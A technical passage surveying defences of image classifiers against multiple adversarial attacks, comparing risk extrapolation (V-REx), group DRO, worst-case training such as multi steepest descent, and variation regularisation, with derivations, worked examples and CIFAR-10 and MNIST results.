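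Little general theory supports this approach. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, point out that MM-REx, like group DRO, only minimises a maximum over a finite list with one entry per domain. They doubt that this captures what makes extrapolation hard. They study a repeated game in which an adversary picks a new combination of domains each round and the learner then updates its model. Without further assumptions, no method has a better worst-case guarantee in this game than pooled training or a noisy variant of it. The result assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and it concerns performance over many rounds. It doesn't rule out gains on particular attacks, but some special feature of attacks would have to explain them.

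### Penalising the variance

Ibrahim and colleagues used the second version, V-REx, which adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\bar R + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(R_i - \bar R\right)^2, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i$$

With β = 0 this is pooled training on domains of equal size, and with a very large β only the equality of the risks matters. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, and they think its smoother gradient may be the reason. In MM-REx the weights on the domains jump whenever a different domain becomes the worst, while in V-REx they change gradually. Krueger and colleagues' formula uses the sum of the risks and Ibrahim and colleagues' uses the mean, so with four domains, β = 10 in the later paper corresponds to β = 40 in the original.

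The gradient shows what the penalty does to each attack. Differentiating the variance gives

$$\frac{2}{m}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\left(\nabla R_i - \nabla \bar R\right) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\,\nabla R_i$$

The term with $\nabla \bar R$ drops out because the differences from the mean add up to zero. Adding the gradient of the average risk gives the full training gradient:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{m}\Big(1 + 2\beta\,(R_i - \bar R)\Big)\nabla R_i$$

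The weight on each attack's gradient therefore depends on how far its loss is from the average. The weights sum to one and can be negative, as in MM-REx. A weight is negative only when the attack's loss is more than 1/(2β) below the average, which is 0.05 for β = 10. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) gives the same derivation but overstates the result, saying that the weight is negative for every domain with below-average loss.

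Once an attack's loss is more than 0.05 below the average, each training step includes a push to raise it. This push applies to whatever the network handles best, usually clean images and weak attacks. The loss may not rise, because all the attacks share one network and a step that helps with a strong attack can help with a weak one too. The threshold is easy to cross. Ibrahim and colleagues mention many settings where the average loss was about 30 times the variance. If the average loss is 1.5, that ratio means a variance of 0.05, so losses typically differ from the average by about 0.22, more than four times the threshold.

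A network can still classify an image correctly when its loss on that image rises. The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 82% and a loss of 0.5 to 61%, and the network is right in both cases. The higher loss causes errors on images that the network was already close to misclassifying. On MNIST, adding the penalty to one pooled model lowered its clean accuracy from 99.0% to 90.0%. The penalty stops pushing an attack's loss up once that loss is within 0.05 of the average, because the attack's weight then becomes positive again.

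### A choice between two models

Suppose that training can end with either of two models, whose losses on three seen attacks are as follows.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst | V-REx, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.99 |
| Model B | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Pooled training selects A for its lower average loss, and group DRO selects A for its lower worst loss. V-REx selects B, even though B has a higher loss than A on every attack in the table. The variance of A's losses is 0.136, so the penalty adds 1.36 to A's average of 0.63, while B's penalty is zero.

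The gradient weights for model A are −2.56 for attack 1, 0.11 for attack 2 and 3.44 for attack 3. V-REx would therefore push the loss on attack 1 up, give attack 2 almost no weight, and push the loss on attack 3 down hard.

V-REx also selects A when β is below about 3.8. When β is above about 12.3, it ranks A below a network that ignores the image and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, because that network has a loss of 2.30 on every image and therefore no variance. The example exaggerates the danger, since A's average loss is only about 5 times the variance, while Ibrahim and colleagues often saw a ratio of 30. Training may also find a model whose losses are both equal and low, which would avoid the trade-off.

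Whether B is the better choice depends on future attacks. If a new attack only mixes the known ones, A's loss can't exceed 1.10 and A is better. But a new attack might exploit the same weakness as attack 3 more strongly. A's loss rises by 0.9 from attack 1 to attack 3. Extending that line by 6% takes A's loss past 1.15, and extending it by 50% takes it to 1.55. B is better in both cases if its own loss stays near 1.15. If the new attack uses a weakness that no seen attack exploited, we can't predict either model's loss from the table.

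So choosing B helps only if A's unequal losses come from a weakness that unseen attacks exploit more strongly than the seen ones do, and B has no weakness of its own that the seen attacks failed to reveal.

### How Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models

Ibrahim and colleagues used two sets of training domains. One had clean images, L-infinity PGD, L-infinity DeepFool and L2 Carlini–Wagner. The other had clean images and PGD in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Clean images counted as a full domain in both, so their loss entered the variance as well as the average. Each training step went as follows:

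1. Take a batch of 128 images and run all three attacks on every image, using the current network.
2. Compute the average loss on each of the four versions of the batch.
3. Add β times the variance of these four numbers to their mean, and update the network.

β was 10 in all but one of the main experiments, where it was 4. They had first picked a value of the same order of magnitude as the average loss divided by the variance, so that neither part of the formula would swamp the other. When they varied β in one CIFAR-10 experiment, larger values improved accuracy against Carlini–Wagner and a strong version of PGD, and smaller values favoured clean images and the L1 and L2 attacks, as the gradient weights would suggest.

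Ibrahim and colleagues first trained an ordinary multi-attack model without the penalty, then switched the penalty on once the model's accuracy against the seen attacks had levelled off or peaked. They reset the optimiser at that point so that momentum from the earlier training would not carry over. On MNIST, the penalty for the first set of attacks began at epoch 726 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and training stopped at epoch 1,125. In the tuned CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalty began at epoch 50 and training stopped at epoch 110.

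Krueger and colleagues found that an early penalty pushes the network towards giving the same answer to every image, which is the easiest way for an untrained network to reduce the variance. If the penalty is raised too late, the network has already memorised its training images and its loss is near zero on all the domains, so there is hardly any variance left to penalise. Sagawa and colleagues had the same problem with group DRO. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty just as the network begins to overfit, but they drew this rule from Colored MNIST runs and had not yet tested it on another task.

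Ibrahim and colleagues also stopped training early, at the epoch with the highest ensemble accuracy on the seen attacks, measured on held-out validation images. They did not use unseen attacks to choose the epoch. Their one small lapse was with models based on multi-steepest descent (MSD), a single attack that combines L1, L2 and L-infinity steps. They had two nearly equal candidates for MSD with REx and two for MSD without it, and in each case they used the test set to choose the better one, though they report only minor differences.

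The penalty adds almost no computation. Most of the compute goes to running three attacks on every image, which earlier multi-attack defences also do. The choice of attacks matters much more than the penalty, since training with DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner took about eight times as much compute as training with three ten-step versions of PGD.

REx also seems to need a suitable starting point. In preliminary runs, it didn't improve a model trained only on L-infinity PGD. MSD yields only one domain, so REx has no variance to penalise. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore took a model trained on MSD and continued training it with REx on the three separate PGD attacks.

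### Every image under every attack

Running three attacks on every image takes a lot of compute. Assigning each image at random to one domain takes less, but Ibrahim and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this significantly reduced robustness, both for REx and for pooled training on several attacks.

Pooled training suffered too, so the variance penalty can't be the whole explanation. One simple cause is that the network trains on 128 altered and unaltered images per step instead of 512.

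The penalty is probably also noisy. Under random assignment, each of the four domains gets its own set of about 32 images from a batch of 128. If the losses of individual images have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 32 images has a standard error of about 0.18. This is over three times the 0.05 threshold, so chance would often decide which attacks get a negative weight. Even if all four true losses were equal, the expected penalty with β = 10 would be about 0.23. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) proves a related result for the extreme case where there are almost as many domains as samples. REx can then fail to pick the stable feature with a probability that doesn't shrink as the data grow.

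Applying every attack to each image removes much of this noise. A hard photograph of a cat tends to raise the loss in all four domains, so its effect cancels when one compares them. Any difference in risk between two attacks on the same images must therefore come from the attacks. Hospitals don't normally share the same patients, so a difference in risk between two hospitals may come from the scanners or the patients.

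The pairing also makes the method less like ordinary domain generalisation. The network learns that four versions of the same picture have the same label, which is close to data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). Some of the benefit may come from that rather than from comparing domains. V-REx uses very little of the information that pairing provides, because it compares only the four average losses and ignores whether different attacks fool the network on the same images.

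### Attacks of unequal difficulty

REx can't distinguish underfitting (too little learned so far) from inherent difficulty, so it can produce the wrong model, as one of Krueger and colleagues' examples shows. In a small linear system, a variable *X*₁ causes the target *Y*, and *Y* causes another variable *X*₂. If only the noise in *X*₂ differs between domains, equalising the risks leads to the right model, which predicts *Y* from *X*₁. But when only the noise in *Y* differs, some domains are inherently harder to predict, and equalising the risks leads to a model that uses the unreliable variable *X*₂ and ignores the real cause, *X*₁.

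Suppose the lowest achievable losses were 0.1 on clean images, 0.5 under L-infinity PGD and 1.5 under Carlini–Wagner. Making the losses exactly equal would then require a loss of at least 1.5 on all three.

With β = 10 and early stopping, Ibrahim and colleagues' models didn't have to reach exactly equal losses across attacks. They could also still improve against their hardest training attack. In the tuned CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalty raised accuracy against Carlini–Wagner from 14.5% to 29.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 76.8%. The network had therefore been at least partly underfitting that attack, so giving it more weight made sense. With a stronger version of the same attack, the loss in clean accuracy might have outweighed the gain in robustness.

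A possible remedy is to compare attacks by how far the model is from the best achievable result on each. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) calls this distance regret and proposes minimising the largest regret. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the idea as subtracting each distribution's intrinsic difficulty.

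Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two sources of numbers. One always gives 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that gives 0 or 1. A model must make the same guess for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

| Guess | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin | Regret on the constant | Regret on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

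Group DRO selects 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. V-REx with β = 10 also selects 0.6, with a score of about 0.26 against 0.32. But 0.6 is far worse than 0.3 on the constant and barely better on the coin, where randomness gives any guess a loss of at least 0.25. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3. Agarwal and Zhang give another example in which group DRO makes the more sensible choice, so regret isn't always the better measure.

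Using regret with REx would mean estimating the lowest achievable loss for each attack. Krueger and colleagues tried something similar in their linear systems by subtracting the variance of *Y* in each domain, but it didn't solve the problem. That correction was crude because the variance of *Y* includes variation that a good model can predict. For attacks, one could train a separate network on each attack and use its loss as the estimate. Even this might not give the true minimum, because in the tuned CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained only on L-infinity PGD scored 47.3% against that attack, while a REx network trained on several attacks scored 48.1%.

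## The view that robustness is the worst case over a set

Risk extrapolation averages a model's loss over all images under each attack, then compares the averages. Many researchers in adversarial robustness would object to the averaging, because a real attacker can choose a different attack for each image.

On this view, robustness is a property of a model and a set *S* of allowed alterations, as in Mądry and colleagues' training formula. Attacks are only tools for finding the worst alteration in *S*. If the worst-case loss is small, the loss is small under every attack within *S*, known or not. Equal losses on a list of known attacks do not guarantee this.

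The definition extends to several kinds of alteration by merging their sets. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of scoring a classifier *f* on sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$:

$$R^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f; S_i), \qquad R^{\text{max}} = R(f;\, S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n)$$

Here *R*(*f*; *S*) is the share of images on which some alteration in *S* causes an error. They used the average to study trade-offs between sets, but called it "not the most appropriate from a security perspective". Their two training strategies match these scores. The "avg" strategy is pooled training, and "max" trains on the highest-loss attack for each image.

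### What an average over images hides

Suppose that every attack *A* on a list stays within *S*. Then

$$\max_{A}\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, A(x), y)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{A} L(\theta, A(x), y)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The left side is the loss under the single strongest attack, the middle is the loss when the attacker picks the strongest attack for each image, and the right side is the loss when the attacker finds the most damaging alteration in *S*. The first inequality holds because no attack can cause a higher loss on an image than the strongest attack for that image. The second holds because every attack's result is in *S*.

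Group DRO minimises the left side, and V-REx uses the average and spread of the same per-attack losses. A security-minded defender cares about the right side, which can be much larger.

Suppose three attacks each fool a model on three of ten images, so that accuracy is 70% under each attack. If the attacks succeed on different images, an attacker who tries all three succeeds on nine, and accuracy falls to 10%. If they succeed on the same three images, accuracy stays at 70%. The variance of the error rates across attacks is zero in both cases, so a penalty on that variance can't distinguish a model with 10% accuracy against such an attacker from one with 70%.

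Low average error gives some protection. The middle term can't exceed the sum of the losses under the separate attacks, so a model with 5% error under each of three attacks has at most 15% error against an attacker who tries them all. The bound weakens as the number of attacks grows, and it doesn't apply to the second inequality.

### Worst image and worst domain

The max strategy trains on the worst attack for each image, as does the 2019 framework of Wang and colleagues, whereas group DRO trains on the attack that is worst over the whole dataset.

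A case with two images and two attacks shows the difference. The entries are losses.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Attack B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Worse attack for each image | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Group DRO compares 0.60 with 0.55 and puts its weight on attack A. It therefore trains on a version of image 1 that the model already handles well and neglects the version that attack B produces. The max strategy trains on attack B for image 1 and attack A for image 2.

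The two approaches coincide if the list of domains is long enough. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, write adversarial training as distributionally robust optimisation with one domain for every function that maps each image to an allowed alteration of it. Some of these functions use attack A on one image and attack B on another. In the ten-image example, choosing among three attacks separately for each image gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 domains instead of three. When the attacks succeed on different images, one of those domains has a 90% error rate, which is the per-image worst case. So someone who holds the worst-case view can describe attacks as domains and still object that one domain per attack leaves out most of what an attacker can do.

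### Trade-offs between norms

A single model may be unable to resist the attacks in every set at once. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple artificial task. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature $x_0$ equals *y* with probability $p_0$ and −*y* otherwise. There are also *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean *yη* and variance 1, where *η* is proportional to 1/√*d*.

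Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, *η* is 0.02 and the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A classifier that adds up the weak features gets a sum of about 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right about 98% of the time. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can move that sum by only 2. An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 0.04 can move every weak feature by that amount, which shifts the sum by 400 and reverses the answer. A classifier that uses the strong feature instead is unaffected by a change of 0.04, but the L1 attacker can use the whole limit on that feature and flip it.

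Their theorem covers all classifiers, not just these two. If the L-infinity limit is 2*η* and the L1 limit is 2, the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. A short argument shows why:

1. Take examples labelled +1 and let the L-infinity attacker lower each weak feature by 2*η*. The weak features now have the distribution that belongs to −1, while the strong feature still points to +1.
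2. Take examples labelled −1 and let the L1 attacker flip the strong feature. It now points to +1 as often as it would for a real +1, while the weak features still have the distribution for −1.
3. The two groups now have identical distributions and opposite labels. Whatever share a classifier gets right in one group, it gets wrong in the other. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%.

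The proof depends on inputs from opposite classes becoming identical once they are altered. Photographs that people can still recognise after the attack don't meet this condition, because some way of classifying them correctly exists. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their distributions are much simpler than real data. They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts.

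Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments found a milder conflict. With limits of 4/255 in L-infinity and about 7.8 in L1, specialist networks reached 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks and 66.2% against L1 attacks, so a single network that matched both could reach at most 66.2% against the union. The max strategy reached 61.1% and the avg strategy 59.4%. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, which they suggest may reflect memorisation. This suggests that robust features that work on new images are hard to learn, rather than that the two kinds of robustness contradict each other as in the theorem.

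The conflict may extend to recolouring. *TaFD* (2026) analyses very small alterations, where the extra loss from an attack is roughly the limit on the alteration's size times the size of the model's gradient. Resisting recolouring means shrinking the part of the gradient along colour directions, while resisting norm-bounded noise means shrinking a different measure of the whole gradient. *TaFD* concludes that joint training can do worse than specialised training when these aims conflict strongly. A zero gradient would satisfy both aims, so they conflict only because a useful classifier can't have a zero gradient everywhere.

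### Multi steepest descent

The max strategy has a practical weakness. It runs a separate PGD search for each norm, and each search ignores the alterations that the other norms allow. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced these searches with one, multi steepest descent (MSD). For each training image it works as follows:

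1. Start with no alteration and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Make three candidate steps from the current alteration. The L-infinity and L2 steps are the same as in PGD. The L1 step changes only a few numbers, chosen from those with the largest gradients.
3. Project each candidate back into the allowed set for its own norm.
4. Compute the loss for all three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.
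5. Repeat from that alteration, for 50 steps on CIFAR-10, and train the network on the result.

The search can take several L2 steps and then switch to L-infinity, which separate searches can't do. The mathematical justification for training on the final alteration alone is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because the search only approximates the maximum.

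The table gives their results for a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The last column is ensemble accuracy over all the attacks they tested.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 PGD only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
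| Max strategy | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Avg strategy | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD has the best worst-case score. On MNIST it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg. It was also easier to tune. About 40% of its MNIST runs passed 50% accuracy on a shorter list of attacks, while only 10% of the max runs passed even 40%.

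However, on CIFAR-10 the avg strategy beat the max strategy by 5.7 points on the score that the max strategy is meant to optimise. Training may not achieve the right objective, so a less suitable one that is easier to optimise can give a better worst case.

The table is also relevant to the ten-image example. The MSD model's accuracy against all three kinds of attack was 47.0%, only a point below its accuracy against L-infinity attacks alone. It would have been about 16% if the three kinds had fooled the model independently of one another. When an L1 or L2 attack on an image succeeded, an L-infinity attack on it usually did too. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern and concluded that most images are robust either to every kind of alteration they tried or to none.

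So the first inequality in the chain is nearly an equality for these CIFAR-10 models, and accuracy against the worst single norm is a good estimate of accuracy in the per-image worst case. The gap is wider on MNIST, where the max model scored 51.0% against its worst norm and 42.1% against all attacks.

### A maximum that nobody can compute

A defender of the domain view can reasonably reply that nobody can compute the maximum over *S* for a large network. A defence described as training on the worst case therefore trains on whatever its attack finds, and its test score also comes from a list of attacks. On this account, the set is an ideal, and since researchers only have lists in practice, they might as well study how robustness carries over from one list to another.

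Testing against a short list of attacks can be misleading. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues trained a network against L-infinity PGD and then tested it against L2 attacks with a limit of 2. Its accuracy was 68.8% under L2 PGD but 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, which searches the same set using only the network's predictions, not its gradients.

Tramèr and Boneh traced this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become less useful to attacks without the network becoming robust. The first layer of such a network learns to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. An L2 attacker can push a blank pixel past that threshold, but PGD misses this attack because the gradient is zero below the threshold. Networks they trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together learned the same thresholding, and the best one was only about 52% accurate once the tests included gradient-free attacks.

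The set view still has an advantage here, because incomplete testing can only overestimate worst-case accuracy. Adding an attack can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it, so the score moves towards the true worst case as testing improves. When Maini and colleagues restarted their attacks up to ten times, accuracy fell by 5 to 10% across all models. The domain view has no equally clear target, because "all attacks that could arise" isn't a defined set.

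Certified training can also avoid the list. It computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole of *S* and trains the network to lower it. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) does this for L2 and L-infinity limits together. However, Tramèr and Boneh noted that certified guarantees are much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training reaches in tests, and expected the gap to grow when several norms are used.

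Better attacks and certificates don't help if *S* leaves out something an attacker can do. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker mix alterations, for example by rotating an image part of the way and then adding noise with a reduced limit. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of a network trained on both kinds from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L1 with L-infinity noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The union of two sets doesn't contain every combination of their members, so a defender who tested only the union would have overestimated the network's robustness.

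Słowik and Bottou argue that the worst-case formula shifts the problem to choosing the set. A set that is too small leaves out harmless-looking changes that attackers can use, while one that is too large includes changes that would confuse people too, and these can dominate training. Perceptual threat models, which measure how different two images look to people, are one attempt to choose a better set.

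### Training on several attacks in 2025 and 2026

Newer papers report higher numbers, but often for something other than the per-image worst case. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate copy of the network for each norm and keeps a running average of the copies' weights, which it periodically loads back into every copy from epoch 75. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reports a "union" accuracy of 55.67%, compared with 52.53% for MSD.

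The "union" score reported for Generalist++ is the average of its two AutoAttack scores, 46.24% in L-infinity and 65.09% in L2. *S2O* (2026) points out that true union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy for any single norm. It is therefore at most 46.24% for Generalist++ and 46.08% for MSD, and the reported three-point lead may not exist in true union accuracy. The case for Generalist++ is stronger with a larger network, where it scored 53.29% in L-infinity and MSD scored 46.65%.

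*S2O* uses the stricter definition. It takes an earlier multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh, adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far over L1, L2 and L-infinity AutoAttack at two settings of the limits. Some work in this tradition also uses the language of domains. *RAMP* (2024), which trains for union accuracy, attributes part of the trade-off between norms to attacks creating different distributions.

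Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, vary only the size limit. Their network takes the limit as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to match. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it scored 45.16% under PGD at 8/255 and 93.85% on unaltered images, while a network trained only at that limit scored 43.10% and 84.07%. But with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, their method scored 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the network trained only at that limit. Hou and Liu report that the method also works at limits absent from training, though these are new settings of the same kind of attack.

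The avg and max strategies both run every attack on every image, so the amount of computation becomes a serious problem as the list of attacks grows. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, choose one of 21 attacks at each step. The list includes three norm-bounded attacks and others that add fog, snow or blur. The choice is made by a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options works best. It favours attacks that have recently reduced the network's losses and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

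On CIFAR-10, their method reached a weighted average accuracy of 51.79% in about 2,400 seconds, while training on all 21 attacks at every step reached 51.46% in about 47,000 seconds. But choosing attacks at random took about as little time as their method and scored 51.41%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The time saving comes from using one attack per step, and the bandit adds little to average accuracy. Because the score is an average over attacks, it doesn't measure accuracy against an attacker who tries all 21 on each image.

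Few of these tests use unseen attacks. The bandit method's main results come from the same 21 attacks it trained on. Generalist++ was tested on natural corruptions absent from training, such as fog and blur, but these are not chosen to make a particular model fail. Its best version scored 77.76% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75.20% for ordinary adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests on unseen norms, L1 and L2, but its models were trained only on L-infinity attacks.

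In 2020, Maini and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by leaving L2 out of MSD training on MNIST. Accuracy under L2 PGD fell by only 2%. This was an easy case because L2 lies between the two norms they kept. L2 PGD is also an unreliable test on MNIST. They saw "no principled reason" to expect a defence to work against attacks outside the set it was trained on.

A side experiment in the bandit paper gives a harder test. Wang, Wei and colleagues added their non-norm attacks to training in groups of three. When they added the edge, fog and texture attacks, accuracy fell slightly on the next group, the prison, whirlpool and polka-dot attacks, which were not yet in training. Accuracy on that group clearly improved once they added it.

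## The view that stable features matter more than the list of attacks

Maini and colleagues saw no principled reason to expect robustness outside the set of alterations used in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) offered one in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. If a network's internal features barely change under the alterations used in training, they may also change little under others. A defender would then gain more from making the features more stable than from training on more attacks.

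### Variation and the gap between threat models

Dai and colleagues call a target threat model unforeseen if it contains everything in the source threat model and more. For example, if a model trained on L2 PGD faces an L-infinity attacker, they take the target to be the union of the L2 and L-infinity sets. If the source contains the target instead, a low worst-case loss on the source guarantees a low loss on the target.

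The average loss of a model *f* under the worst alteration in threat model *N* is $L_N(f)$, and $\hat L_S(f)$ is the same loss measured on the training images with source *S*. The gap between $\hat L_S(f)$, which the defender measures, and the loss under the target *T* has two parts. One is ordinary overfitting to the training images, $L_S(f) - \hat L_S(f)$, which earlier theory had studied. The other is the rise in loss that the new alterations cause, $L_T(f) - L_S(f)$, which Dai and colleagues set out to bound.

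They treat the network as a feature extractor *h*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier. The variation of *h* over a threat model *N* is

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\right]$$

Variation is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over all images. It doesn't use labels, so it includes feature changes that cause no error.

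Suppose the loss changes at most ρ times as fast as the network's output, and the output changes at most σ times as fast as the features. The theorem is then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

The proof is short:

1. For one image, take the worst alteration in *T* and the worst in *S*. The gap is the difference between their losses.
2. That difference is at most ρσ times the distance between the features of the two altered images.
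3. Both altered images are in *T*, because *T* contains *S*. The distance between them therefore can't exceed the largest distance between any two versions in *T*, and averaging over images gives the variation.

The bound is loose, since it stays above zero even when *S* and *T* are the same and the gap is zero. A tighter version uses the distance in feature space from each target alteration to the nearest source alteration. By that measure, a target is hard if it can move the features to places that no source alteration reaches.

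### Expansion functions

A defender who doesn't know *T* can't compute V(*h*, *T*). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function *s*, which turns variation on the source into a ceiling on variation on the target:

$$V(h, T) \le s\big(V(h, S)\big)$$

This must hold for every feature extractor the model could learn. The function *s* must also be increasing, never fall below its input, and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the gap is at most ρσ*s*(V(*h*, *S*)), and the defender can reduce this bound by lowering source variation, without knowing *T* or *s*.

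An expansion function may not exist, for example when the source allows no alterations, as in ordinary training. Every feature extractor then has zero source variation, however unstable its features are under attack, so the source gives no information about stability. Since *s*(0) must be zero, *s* could be an expansion function only if every extractor's features were perfectly stable under attack.

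For linear features, *h*(*x*) = *Wx* + *b*, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between norm-bounded threat models, assuming a limit on the ratio between the most and the least that *W* stretches its inputs. For example, suppose the source allows L2 changes of up to 0.5 and the target also allows L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, those L-infinity changes have an L2 length of at most 1.74, about 3.5 times the source limit. Linear features move in proportion to the change in the input, so they can move at most about 3.5 times as far under the target as under the source.

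There is no such proof for neural networks. Dai and colleagues measured source and target variation on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each of two sources, L2 and L-infinity. In every comparison, including those with StAdv (an attack that bends the picture) as the target, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. With StAdv as the source, a straight line fitted poorly, because target variation rose steeply near zero and more slowly after that. This is a problem for a defender who trains on StAdv, since lowering source variation moves the model into the steep part. The 315 trained networks are also only a sample, while the definition covers every network the model could become.

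### Domains replaced by a set

The expansion function comes from domain generalisation. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* to relate the training domains to the larger collection of domains in which a model will be used. For each label, their variation measures how much a feature's distribution differs between the two domains that differ most. With a linear classifier on top of the features, the rise in worst-domain loss is at most a constant times *s*(variation).

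Ye and colleagues also require a feature to be informative, meaning that its distribution differs between labels in every training domain. They tested whether this requirement was necessary on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, using about two million features from thousands of trained networks. Some uninformative features hardly varied across the training domains but varied a lot in other domains, so no expansion function could cover all the features. An expansion function did exist once they excluded features with an informativeness below 0.15.

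Ye and colleagues also give an example similar to the earlier one of digits with thick and thin borders, but with background colours. The colour is informative and perfectly stable across the training domains but reverses in a new one, so no expansion function exists.

Dai and colleagues replace the list of domains with the set of allowed versions of each image. Their measure of variation needs only one source threat model, and they can compute it with gradients and penalise it during training. They also measure it for each image, so an attack that swapped the features of two cats would count as variation even though it left the distribution of features for "cat" unchanged. V-REx can also miss unstable features, because two attacks that both change the features a lot may cause equal average losses.

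But they drop the informativeness condition. A network that ignores its input has zero variation but is useless, so the classification loss has to keep the features informative during training. The Office-Home result also suggests that an expansion function covering every possible feature extractor may be too strict a requirement for real networks.

### Training for low variation

Variation regularisation adds the variation to the usual adversarial loss, with a weight λ:

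$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'')\rVert_2\right]$$

To estimate the second term, the method starts two copies of an image at random points in the allowed set, then uses PGD to drive their features apart. This can triple the computation needed for training. In the main experiments, the features are the logits, so σ is 1.

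Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single source attack, either L2 with a limit of 0.5 or L-infinity with a limit of 8/255. They tested it on larger limits, StAdv and the recolouring attack RecolorAdv. Each target in the table also includes the source attack, and the last column shows accuracy against all the attacks together.

| Source | λ | No attack | Source | L-infinity, 12/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv | All |
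|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 6.44 | 34.72 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| L2 | 1 | 85.21 | 67.38 | 13.43 | 40.74 | 34.40 | 11.77 |
| L-infinity | 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 24.94 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 24.38 | 18.62 | 12.59 |

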